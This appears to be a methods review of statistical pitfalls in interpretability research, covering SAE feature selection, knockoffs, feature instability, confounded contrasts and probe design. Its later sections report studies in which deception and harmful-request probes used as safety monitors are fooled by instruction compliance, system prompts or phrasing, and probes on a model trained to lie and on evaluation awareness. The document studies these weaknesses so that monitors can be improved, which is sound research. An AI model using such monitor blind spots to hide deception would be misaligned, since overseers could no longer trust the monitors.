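Selective inference uses all the data both to select a feature and to estimate its effect, but calculates the confidence interval on the condition that this feature was selected. In the simplest case, explained by Neufeld and colleagues, the feature with the largest estimate is selected. Its estimate must exceed the runner-up's, so the calculation uses a bell curve with everything below the runner-up cut off. If the winner is at 4.3 standard errors and the runner-up at 2.0, the 90% interval runs from about 2.5 to 5.9, nearly the same as without the correction. If the runner-up is at 4.2, the interval runs from about −26 to 4.7, which is too wide to be useful. Near-ties like this are common at the top of a list of 32,000. The method also needs an exact selection rule, so unlike a held-out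 test, it can't correct for somebody browsing latents until one looks interesting.

Neufeld and colleagues prefer such conditional guarantees to Bonferroni's for estimating the size of an effect. In one simulation, they gave one candidate a true value of 4 and all the others zero. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but when the wrong candidate won, they did so only 81% of the time, which is below the intended 90%.

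### Knockoffs, and 129 sentiment features

The knockoff method is a more elaborate remedy that pairs every feature with a fake one for comparison. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies it to SAE latents and describes this as the method's first use in interpretability. The procedure has four steps.

1. For each feature, generate a knockoff, a synthetic variable that has the same correlations with the other features as the original does. The labels play no part in this step.
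2. Train one classifier on the originals and knockoffs together. This gives each original a weight $\beta_j$ and each knockoff a weight $\tilde\beta_j$.
3. Calculate $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, which is positive if the original beats its knockoff.
4. Select every feature with $W_j$ at or above the smallest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q$$

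A feature that adds no information about the label should score below its knockoff as often as above it. The number of features that score far below their knockoffs is therefore an estimate of how many useless features score equally far above theirs.

Enkhbayar used an SAE with 32,768 latents on one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, and kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. At a target rate of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed, so at most 11 latents were at −0.158 or below. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

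The first half of that conclusion is reasonable if the knockoffs are valid, though it applies only to the most active 1.6% of the dictionary. The second half doesn't follow. A latent can miss the threshold because its effect is weak, the sample is too small, or another latent carries the same information. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds anything to what the other features provide, and if two latents both respond to "terrible", the classifier may need only one of them. Redundancy also weakens the test. When some latents are nearly combinations of others, the paper's method produces knockoffs that are almost copies of the originals, which makes even a real feature hard to distinguish from its knockoff.

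Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative statistics, down to −0.445, as evidence of misleading latents that a naive analysis would have chosen. But useless features should produce negative values about half the time, and the procedure relies on this to set its threshold. Of the 332 positive statistics the paper reports, 129 belong to selected latents. That leaves 203 positive statistics among the rejected latents, against 180 that were zero or negative. This split is close to even, so it gives no reason to treat the negative ones as a special group.

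Two other results are weaker than they appear. The selected latents have a mean $W$ 5.4 times the average size of the rejected latents' $W$, and Cohen's d between the groups is 1.79. But the paper used $W$ to sort the latents into these groups, so comparing the groups on $W$ is double dipping. Drawing 512 numbers from a single normal distribution and labeling the top quarter "selected" gives a d of about 2.5. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on its training sentences, and the paper gives no held-out figure.

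The knockoffs may not have been valid, because the guarantee requires knowing how the features are distributed. According to the abstract, the method approximates the real distribution with a Gaussian (bell curve), although the list of contributions describes the method as assuming no normality. One of the selected latents is active on 5.2% of sentences and zero on the rest. Its Gaussian knockoff is hardly ever exactly zero and is often negative, so the two have very different distributions even if their correlations match.

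How much this matters is uncertain. Barber, Candès and Samworth proved in *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) that the false discovery rate rises in proportion to the error in the assumed distribution of each feature given the others, so small errors do little harm. In a simulation in *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning* (2019), a Gaussian method controlled the rate well even when features took almost only three values. However, *Nonparametric Bayesian Knockoff Generators for Feature Selection Under Complex Data Structure* (2021) reports that for features drawn from mixtures of distributions, a more flexible generator controlled the rate better than the Gaussian one and found more of the real features. Nobody seems to have settled the question for SAE latents. One could do so by keeping the real activations, inventing labels that depend on a few known latents, and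 counting how many of the others the procedure selects.

Even a perfect list would contain only features associated with the label, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that this association can reveal little about a feature's effect. They selected latents with an association test and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, then ablated them on held-out prompts. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the top-ranked of 39 selected latents barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. They picked this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Across four models, though, predictions from a linear probe got the direction of an ablation's effect right only 17% to 35% of the time. Many of the wrong predictions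 were of no effect, because the probe used only the last token and the latent was active earlier.

### Hallucination neurons

Correlated features are a problem even when a selection passes its held-out test. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that a very small set of neurons can predict when a language model will hallucinate, or give a made-up answer. The researchers trained a probe with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and drives most weights to zero. They called the neurons with nonzero weights "H-Neurons". The probe also worked on questions from other fields and on questions about invented things.

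A probe trained with an L1 penalty selects arbitrarily among neurons that carry the same information. If two neurons always have the same activation, the probe makes the same predictions with a weight of 1 on the first, 1 on the second, or 0.5 on each, and the penalty is 1 in every case. When the two are only nearly identical, which one the probe keeps depends on small random variations in the sample. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is lower when the weight is split evenly (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, compared with 1 for a single neuron), so the probe keeps both.

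Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked whether this had happened. They had Google's Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it answer every question ten times, and for each model kept only the questions it got right every time or never. From 348,160 neurons, the probes for Gemma selected nine on general trivia, eight on biomedical questions and four on web searches. These probes still detected hallucinations, with AUROCs of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.63 respectively. The AUROC is the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores above a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

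The choice of neurons was much less reliable. In the runs used for these checks, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When the researchers resampled the trivia questions and trained again, two selections of ten neurons typically shared about six. Between none and a quarter of the neurons that the L1 probe selected ranked equally high with an L2 penalty. The web-search and biomedical selections shared no neurons, yet the probe trained on web searches scored 0.81 on the biomedical questions. The information therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, and different small samples of them work about equally well.

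Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons are predictive and have a causal effect, but are not unique. The evidence for a causal effect is weaker than that wording suggests. Setting the nine trivia neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. But zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may not be specific to the trivia neurons. If those neurons promoted hallucination, one might also expect accuracy to rise without them. Doubling their activation lowered accuracy slightly too. General damage to the model could explain all these results, and the researchers say that they did not test for it.

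One neuron in layer 16 did recur, in two of the selections for Gemma and one for the medical model. The researchers suggest ablating it by itself. Since it also has correlated neighbours, a good comparison would be to ablate those instead of random neurons.

### Do the same features appear in another training run?

With SAEs, the list of candidates depends partly on chance, because training starts from random weights and a different random seed produces a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched latents between the two dictionaries and counted a match as shared if the cosine between the two directions was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. They found that 30% of latents were shared in dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama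 3 8B, and 42% in dictionaries of 32,000 for the smaller Pythia 160M. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia latents occurred in only one dictionary. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than the newer TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token.

An unshared latent can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 in detection, but its closest partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of non-English words. Paulo and Belrose therefore see an SAE as one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than an inventory of the features that the model "truly" uses.

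In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent recurred. On average, a latent had a match in 75% of the other runs, though their matching rule compared only decoder directions and let several latents share one match. Most latents recurred either nearly always or almost never. Those that almost never recurred activated less often and had more superficial meanings. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their explanations, compared with 11.3% for the stable latents. Removing the unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their less frequent activation.

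As a group, however, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Similarly, two people can describe the same positions on a flat field using different directions, one with north and east and the other with north-east and south-east. Each SAE run may recover the right region but with different axes. If so, a claim about the region might replicate even when a claim about one latent does not.

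### When importance selects artefacts

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that for many models the most important features are the least likely to recur in another training run. The results above suggest the opposite, that features that matter to the model should recur and so could be chosen by importance. Delisle and Tan measured importance as the rise in the model's prediction loss when one latent is set to zero. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

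The cause is a few tokens, often the first in a text, whose activation vectors have a few enormous entries. Early layers produce these massive activations, and later layers use them to mark tokens that attract attention by default. The entries are so large that almost all the variation in the activations lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer and 99.9% in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B.

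An SAE has to rebuild this component, and there are infinitely many ways to do it. Let $v$ be the direction of PC1 and $a$ the (positive) amount to rebuild. One latent that points along $v$ would be enough. But two latents that lean away from it in opposite directions do equally well:

$$a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\, d_+ + \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\, d_-, \qquad d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

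Here $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$, and $\theta$ is the angle of the lean. The components along $u$ cancel, so the sum is exactly $a\,v$. Another run can use a different $u$, so its latents will look unrelated. Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles. They found 38 to 106 in each dictionary, about 1% of the active latents, and almost none had a match in another run.

The same arithmetic explains why tiles look important. Removing $d_+$ alone leaves nothing to cancel the sideways part of $d_-$. With a lean of 80 degrees, the error is then 2.9 times as large as the whole component, whereas removing both latents leaves an error no larger than the component. The ablation score therefore measures how much the removal disrupts a cancellation that the SAE created. In four models, removing only the parts of the top latents that are perpendicular to PC1 reproduced 88% to 100% of the latents'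 average effect.

This is compatible with the finding that stable GPT-2 features matter more, because that result came from random samples of latents, in which a few dozen tiles have little effect. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence. The top 50 latents, which are the ones people study, are the exception.

PC1 distorts the usual measure of an SAE's quality as well. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is a weighted average:

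$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly zero. In Qwen, the variance outside PC1 has a weight of only 0.00112. The SAE leaves 33.0% of that variance unexplained, but this adds only 0.037% (0.00112 × 33.0%) to the total unexplained variance, so the headline figure is 99.96% explained. That figure understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 890.

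| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 | Top 50 that recur | Top 50 that recur after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

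The correction in the last column is to subtract the PC1 component, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back before the activation returns to the model. In Qwen this also cut the unexplained share outside PC1 from 33.0% to 21.8%, but in the other models the gain was under 5%. Before ranking latents, researchers who already have an SAE can drop every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This removes at most 4% of the active latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur. In GPT-2, the average effect of the new top latents is about a seventh of that of the old ones.

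The corrected lists were more useful in one practical test, though the gain was small in some models and absent in one. Delisle and Tan copied the activations of five latents from one sentence into another to try to switch the model's choice between "is" and "are". With the old top 50, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they dropped the PC1 latents, it worked 9% of the time in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen. It failed with both lists in Pythia-160M.

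The extent of the problem depends on the model, the SAE and the ablation. It did not appear in the Gemma models, and in SAEs with an L1 penalty, 95% to 100% of the top 50 latents already recurred. The penalty discourages tiles because leaning latents need larger activations to produce the same sum. In GPT-2, leaving the first token out of the ranking raised recurrence from 5.5% to 70%. Replacing a latent's activation with another of its own nonzero values, instead of zero, raised recurrence in GPT-2 to 83%, but the same change gave only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. In several public dictionaries, including the original Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the headline error and the error outside PC1 are almost equal. For Gemma Scope 2, the error outside PC1 is about twice the headline error.

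The correction also leaves the rest of the dictionary about as unstable as before, with 44% to 68% of latents recurring across runs. Recurrence is a modest standard, because every run trains on the same activations. If deceptive texts in the data are also informal, a latent for informal speech can recur in every run and still get the label "deception".

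## Confounded comparisons between two sets of text

The contrastive method, a very common way of finding features, is particularly prone to this kind of confounding. A researcher collects texts that show some behaviour and texts that don't, runs both sets through the model, ranks the features by how much their activations differ between the sets, and names the top ones after the behaviour.

A researcher looking for reasoning features might compare worked solutions to maths problems with ordinary web pages. The solutions contain more reasoning, but they also contain more equations, more words like "wait" and "let's", and a clearly marked final answer, and another language model may have written them. A feature that responds to any of these differences will separate the two sets. Comparing long solutions with bare answers to the same problems would hold the topic fixed, but length and wording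 would differ even more.

A difference in length alone can make a feature's recorded activations differ between two sets of text. Researchers often record only a feature's highest activation in each text, and a longer text has more tokens on which the feature could activate. A feature that activates on a random 1% of tokens will activate at least once in 39% of 50-token texts and in 99% of 500-token texts.

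### Candidate reasoning features

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning case in detail in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They call an SAE latent a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- It activates reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- It does not activate on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
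- Its activation stays about the same when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

The contrastive method tests only the first. To find candidates, the researchers took 1,000 texts each from a set of hard maths problems with written-out reasoning, a set of general questions with reasoning, and the Pile, a large collection of general text. They cut every text to 64 tokens, which removes the length problem, and recorded each latent's highest activation. Then they ranked the latents by Cohen's d and kept the top 100. They did this for each reasoning set at a total of seven layers across three models, which gives 14 configurations.

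The average d of the top 100 was between 0.68 and 1.04. With 1,000 texts per group, chance would produce a maximum of about 0.2, so these latents distinguish the two sets. But the lists depended heavily on the reasoning set. In the six Gemma 3 layers, the top 100 for maths and the top 100 for general questions shared between 11 and 32 latents. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but we would expect more overlap if most of the latents were on the lists because of reasoning itself.

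Two choices probably tilted the lists towards superficial cues. The first was comparing maths solutions with the Pile, since the two still differ in topic and source. The second was recording only the highest activation, so a latent that responds to a single "wait" can score as high as one that stays active throughout an argument. Ma and colleagues followed earlier studies in using this kind of contrast, so their results are more informative about how researchers have been finding reasoning features than about what a cleaner comparison would find.

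### Inserting a few tokens

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each candidate most strongly in the reasoning texts, and inserted a few of them into passages from the Pile. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or inserting a common three-token phrase. For each method they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, and they classified the candidate by the largest of the eight values of d. They counted a d of 0.8 or more as a large effect, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium and 0.2 to 0.5 as small.

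In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded. The table includes the two extremes and some of the additional models.

| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Large effect | Medium | Small | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Maths | 63% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Maths | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General | 25% | 14% | 20% | 41% |
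| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | Maths | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | General | 6% | 4% | 33% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | General | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |

The headline range includes small effects. A latent counts as responding even if its d is 1.0 between reasoning and other text but only 0.25 after the insertion, in which case the inserted tokens explain little of the original difference. If we count only medium and large effects, the range is 29% to 75% for the main configurations and 8% to 20% for the two Gemma 2 models.

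Keeping the strongest of eight results is a selection effect, but chance adds little to the measured effect here. With 500 passages per group, the standard error of d is about 0.06. For a latent that doesn't respond at all, the best of eight independent results would average about 0.09 and would exceed 0.2 less than 1% of the time. But the strongest result shows only that at least one way of inserting the tokens activates the latent, which is a weaker claim than that the tokens usually activate it. The researchers could have chosen the best method on half of the passages and measured its effect on the other half, or reported all eight results.

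A more serious problem is that passages with inserted tokens were compared with unaltered passages. In the Gemma 3 12B configuration in the table, putting tokens at the start was the most effective method for 69.7% of the latents. The start of a text often has unusual activations, and a few stray words make any passage less natural. Inserting equally common tokens unrelated to the latent would show how much of the response is specific to the cue words.

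The measured size of the response also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. In the same configuration, the mean activation across latents was 417 on unaltered passages, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so the insertion seems to reproduce almost the whole difference between unaltered passages and reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the insertion reproduces only about a third of the difference. This suggests that a few very active latents dominate the means.

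### Searching for counterexamples

Some candidates did not respond to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples to these. The model received a latent's top tokens and some passages that strongly activated it, and proposed a pattern that the latent might be detecting. It then wrote five passages that fit the pattern but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the latent's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended once it had found three of each, or after ten rounds.

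The researchers ran this search on 248 latents, and none met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Gemini classified 236 of them as confounded with high confidence. Another 126 tests, on other models and with other ranking methods, also found none. The paper reports the length of the search for 153 latents. Three quarters of these needed at most two rounds, and three used all ten.

The examples are often convincing. One latent in Gemma 3 4B responded to sentences that start with a purpose and continue with "first", "then" and "must", including directions for tourists going to a jungle temple. Another responded to words like "separately" and "individually", including in instructions for packing china.

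Other examples are more doubtful. In one reasoning passage, the writer describes thinking over which developments in AI to mention. The supposed paraphrase leaves out this deliberation and states only that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so a genuine reasoning feature should also stop activating. Directions for crossing a mountain pass contain a plan, and some readers would classify planning as reasoning. Since Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification, having people label the passages without seeing the activations would help.

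The search also needs a positive control, a feature already known to track meaning, which the search should not reject. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, so the search might reject every feature, even a genuine one. Nobody has measured how often it accepts genuine features. If it accepts half of them, finding none in 248 implies (with 95% confidence) that at most about 2.4% of such latents are genuine. If it accepts only one in twenty, the limit is about 24%.

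*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides something close to a positive control. The team trained SAEs on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, instead of on single-token activations. They chose one latent for each of five kinds of reasoning and fixed its threshold before testing it on new passages. One kind was backtracking, where the writer gives up a plan and tries another. Some test passages described backtracking without cue words such as "wait", and others kept the cue words without any backtracking. The best chunk-level SAE's latent detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cue words, while latents from two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%.

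A single latent can therefore pass a good part of such a test, and the poor result for token-level SAEs agrees with what Ma and colleagues found. But the comparison is imperfect, because a fixed set of rewrites is a much easier test than a search that continues until it succeeds.

Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests apply to single latents. Twenty latents might each follow a different cue and together track reasoning quite well, or reasoning might lie along a direction that no latent matches. One could train a probe on all the latents and run it on the same rewrites. (A small steering test, on three latents, lowered the model's benchmark scores or left them unchanged.)

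### Why sparsity may favour cues

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why SAEs might pick up cues instead of reasoning. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that appears in every reasoning text, such as "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, averages zero, and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an expected squared length (or energy) of 1.

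Suppose the SAE's dictionary contains exactly these $k$ directions, all at right angles, and $x_i$ is the true amount along direction $i$. An L1 penalty of size $\lambda$ then moves every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that:

$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right)$$

Take a penalty of 0.4, a cue of size 1, and 100 varying directions with $b = 1$. The cue keeps 0.8 of its amplitude. The varying part has the same total energy as the cue, but each of its coefficients has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The threshold of 0.2 is two standard deviations, so about 95% of these coefficients become zero and the rest shrink. The theorem gives an upper bound on the energy that survives:

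$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_{2:k}\rVert_2^2\right] \le b^2\,\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $u$ is 2, so at most 5.4% of the varying part's energy survives. In this model, about 1.2% survives, compared with 64% of the cue's energy. With 10 varying directions instead of 100, about 32% of the varying part's energy would survive. The paper proves a similar bound for SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents.

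The argument assumes that the reasoning part of the activation has no constant component. If all reasoning shared a direction of its own, also of size 1, that direction would keep 0.8 of its amplitude, just as the cue does. The theorem shows that sparsity favours constant components over varying ones, but it does not establish whether reasoning has a constant component. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments.

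### Better reasoning or finished answers?

A comparison can still be confounded when both sets contain reasoning. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) used solutions that a model wrote during reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt with a reward. They labelled 1,000 high-reward solutions "good reasoning" and 1,000 low-reward ones "bad reasoning", trained an SAE on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on these texts, and looked for latents that separate the two groups.

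The researchers measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when every point lies much closer to its own group than to the other, and near 0 when the groups overlap. The score was 0.005 over all 16,384 latents. It rose to 0.79 when they kept only the latents that separated the groups well and projected those onto a map. They acknowledge that much of this increase is double dipping. An SAE trained on ordinary text scored 0.02 at best.

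The two groups also differed in ways that have little to do with reasoning quality. Of the good solutions, 99% boxed their final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. All of the good solutions properly closed their reasoning section, compared with 83% of the bad ones. The median length was 1,211 words for good solutions and 453 for bad ones. A classifier that used only length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether the answer was boxed reached an AUROC of 0.70. One that used word counts reached 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out texts.

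Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly separate finished solutions from unfinished ones, which is plausible, but their results don't quite establish it. The 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.20. The word-count classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed the answer-formatting words, so other differences in vocabulary also separate the groups, and these could be related to how good the reasoning is. The experiment was also small and was run only once. A direct test would compare high-reward and low-reward solutions of similar length that all end in a boxed answer.

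Classifiers like these can check any contrastive result with little compute. If word counts separate two sets of text almost as well as the model's activations do, the activations may reflect little more than vocabulary.

### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who train probes met a related problem earlier. A probe can score well because the activations contain the information, or because the probe has learned the task from its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed using control tasks to tell these apart. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task only by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

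Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe is slightly more accurate on real tags, but that accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because the probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% and 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 and 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

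*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that random labels do not guarantee that the activations are useless for the control task. Its own method reached 74% on random tags, which made it look unselective, but other tests in the paper suggested that it was selective.

Control tasks also don't detect confounding. In the film-script example, a probe would do badly on random labels and very well on the real ones, so it would look highly selective even though it detected only style.

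### Lie detectors that follow instructions

Confounding has more serious consequences when people want to use a probe as a safety monitor. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception. Three models answered factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The study counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant.

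Most of the probes did well at first on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But the true answers all followed one system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and the false ones followed another, so a probe could succeed by distinguishing the prompts. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt. They also asked simple questions with a formatting instruction that only the false answer obeyed. For example, when they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the true answer was "(13)" and the false answer was "[11]".

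| What the probe's training data contrasts | Different system prompts | Same system prompt | False answer obeys the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
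| The same, plus another topic and questions where the instruction demands a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.032 means the probe almost always ranked the false answer as more truthful. Only one of the earlier probes scored above 0.5 on this test, and its scores were often inverted. In the probes' training data, true answers had mostly been the ones that complied with what the model should do, and the probes seem to have learned to detect compliance.

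The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because they designed its training data to break the link between truth and compliance. The score of 0.976 with the same system prompt is better evidence, because the probe's training data did not include these characters.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) interprets a similar sensitivity more favourably. It finds that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in deception probes' performance, while the training data explained 2.5%, and concludes that the probes detect the intent to deceive. Some of them may, but an instruction to deceive simultaneously changes the model's intent, the wording of the prompt and what counts as compliance, so the percentages can't show which of these a probe responds to. *Position* (2026) reports that deception probes often responded to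 honest texts that contained sarcasm or recited something false.

Sometimes the two explanations make identical predictions on all the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing. In the paper's game, a model learns a secret bit (0 or 1) and should tell it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be detecting either. On conversations with rivals, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in a version of Gemma 2 9B that always lied to rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the information was still there, although the first probe's score could easily look like evidence that the model had hidden or lost it. The second probe also had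 about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.

### Matched pairs

The most direct remedy is to make pairs of texts that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did this for probes that detect harmful requests. These probes were more than 98% accurate on texts like their training data, but a simple classifier based on word counts usually exceeded 95% too. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless requests, the probes classified at least 83% of them correctly, so the probes had learned how people phrase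 harmful requests. They had also learned some trigger words, since they classified 40% to 80% of harmless questions like "How to kill a Python process" as harmful.

Matched pairs also make the estimate more precise. If activations have standard deviation $\sigma$ in both groups, and the two members of a pair correlate at $\rho$, the standard error of the mean difference over $n$ pairs is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

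With a correlation of 0.75, this is half the standard error for unmatched texts, so a quarter as many texts give the same precision.

Editing can introduce a new confounder, especially if a language model rewrites only one text in each pair. It's safer to have the same model rewrite both. It's usually easy to decide to hold topic and source fixed, but length is a harder choice. Careful reasoning takes more words, so matching on length can remove part of a real effect along with the confounding. If the claim is that a feature responds to reasoning and not just to its length, both texts should be the same length.

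### Crossed designs

A crossed design includes every combination of the concept and the suspected confounder. Suppose a latent has these average activations:

| | With "wait" | Without "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| No backtracking | 2.9 | 1.0 |

This latent detects the word "wait", which adds 1.9 in either row, while backtracking adds only 0.1 in either column. An ordinary contrastive study compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one, so it finds a difference of 2.0 that combines both effects.

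If the top left cell were 3.0 and the other three were 1.0, the latent would respond only to the combination, perhaps to "wait" in the sense of reconsidering. It would fail the third criterion of Ma and colleagues because it would not respond to a paraphrase without the word. But it would still be wrong to call it a word detector, because it would not respond to "Please wait by the entrance" either.

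In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used a crossed design to study whether models can tell a test from ordinary use. Earlier researchers had trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from user requests, but the two also differ in format. Devbunova matched the two sets for length and added the missing combinations of purpose and format: user requests rewritten as benchmark items, and conversational prompts from a test of dialogue. The table gives the share of prompts that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests.

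| Prompts | Ordinary training | Training on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark items | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe clearly responded to format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, barely changed its classifications. The rewriting also produced an artefact of the kind described above, because the rewriting model filled in answers to some items. Before Devbunova removed these, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

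The second column is harder to interpret. Devbunova concludes that the new probe learned the difference between testing and use. However, all the ordinary-use prompts came from one collection of user conversations, and all the test prompts came from other sources, so the probe may have learned to recognise the source. It also classified all 920 prompts from two sets of safety tests as ordinary use. Those prompts look like requests from malicious users, so even a good probe might miss them, but the result is little evidence that the probe detects testing in general.

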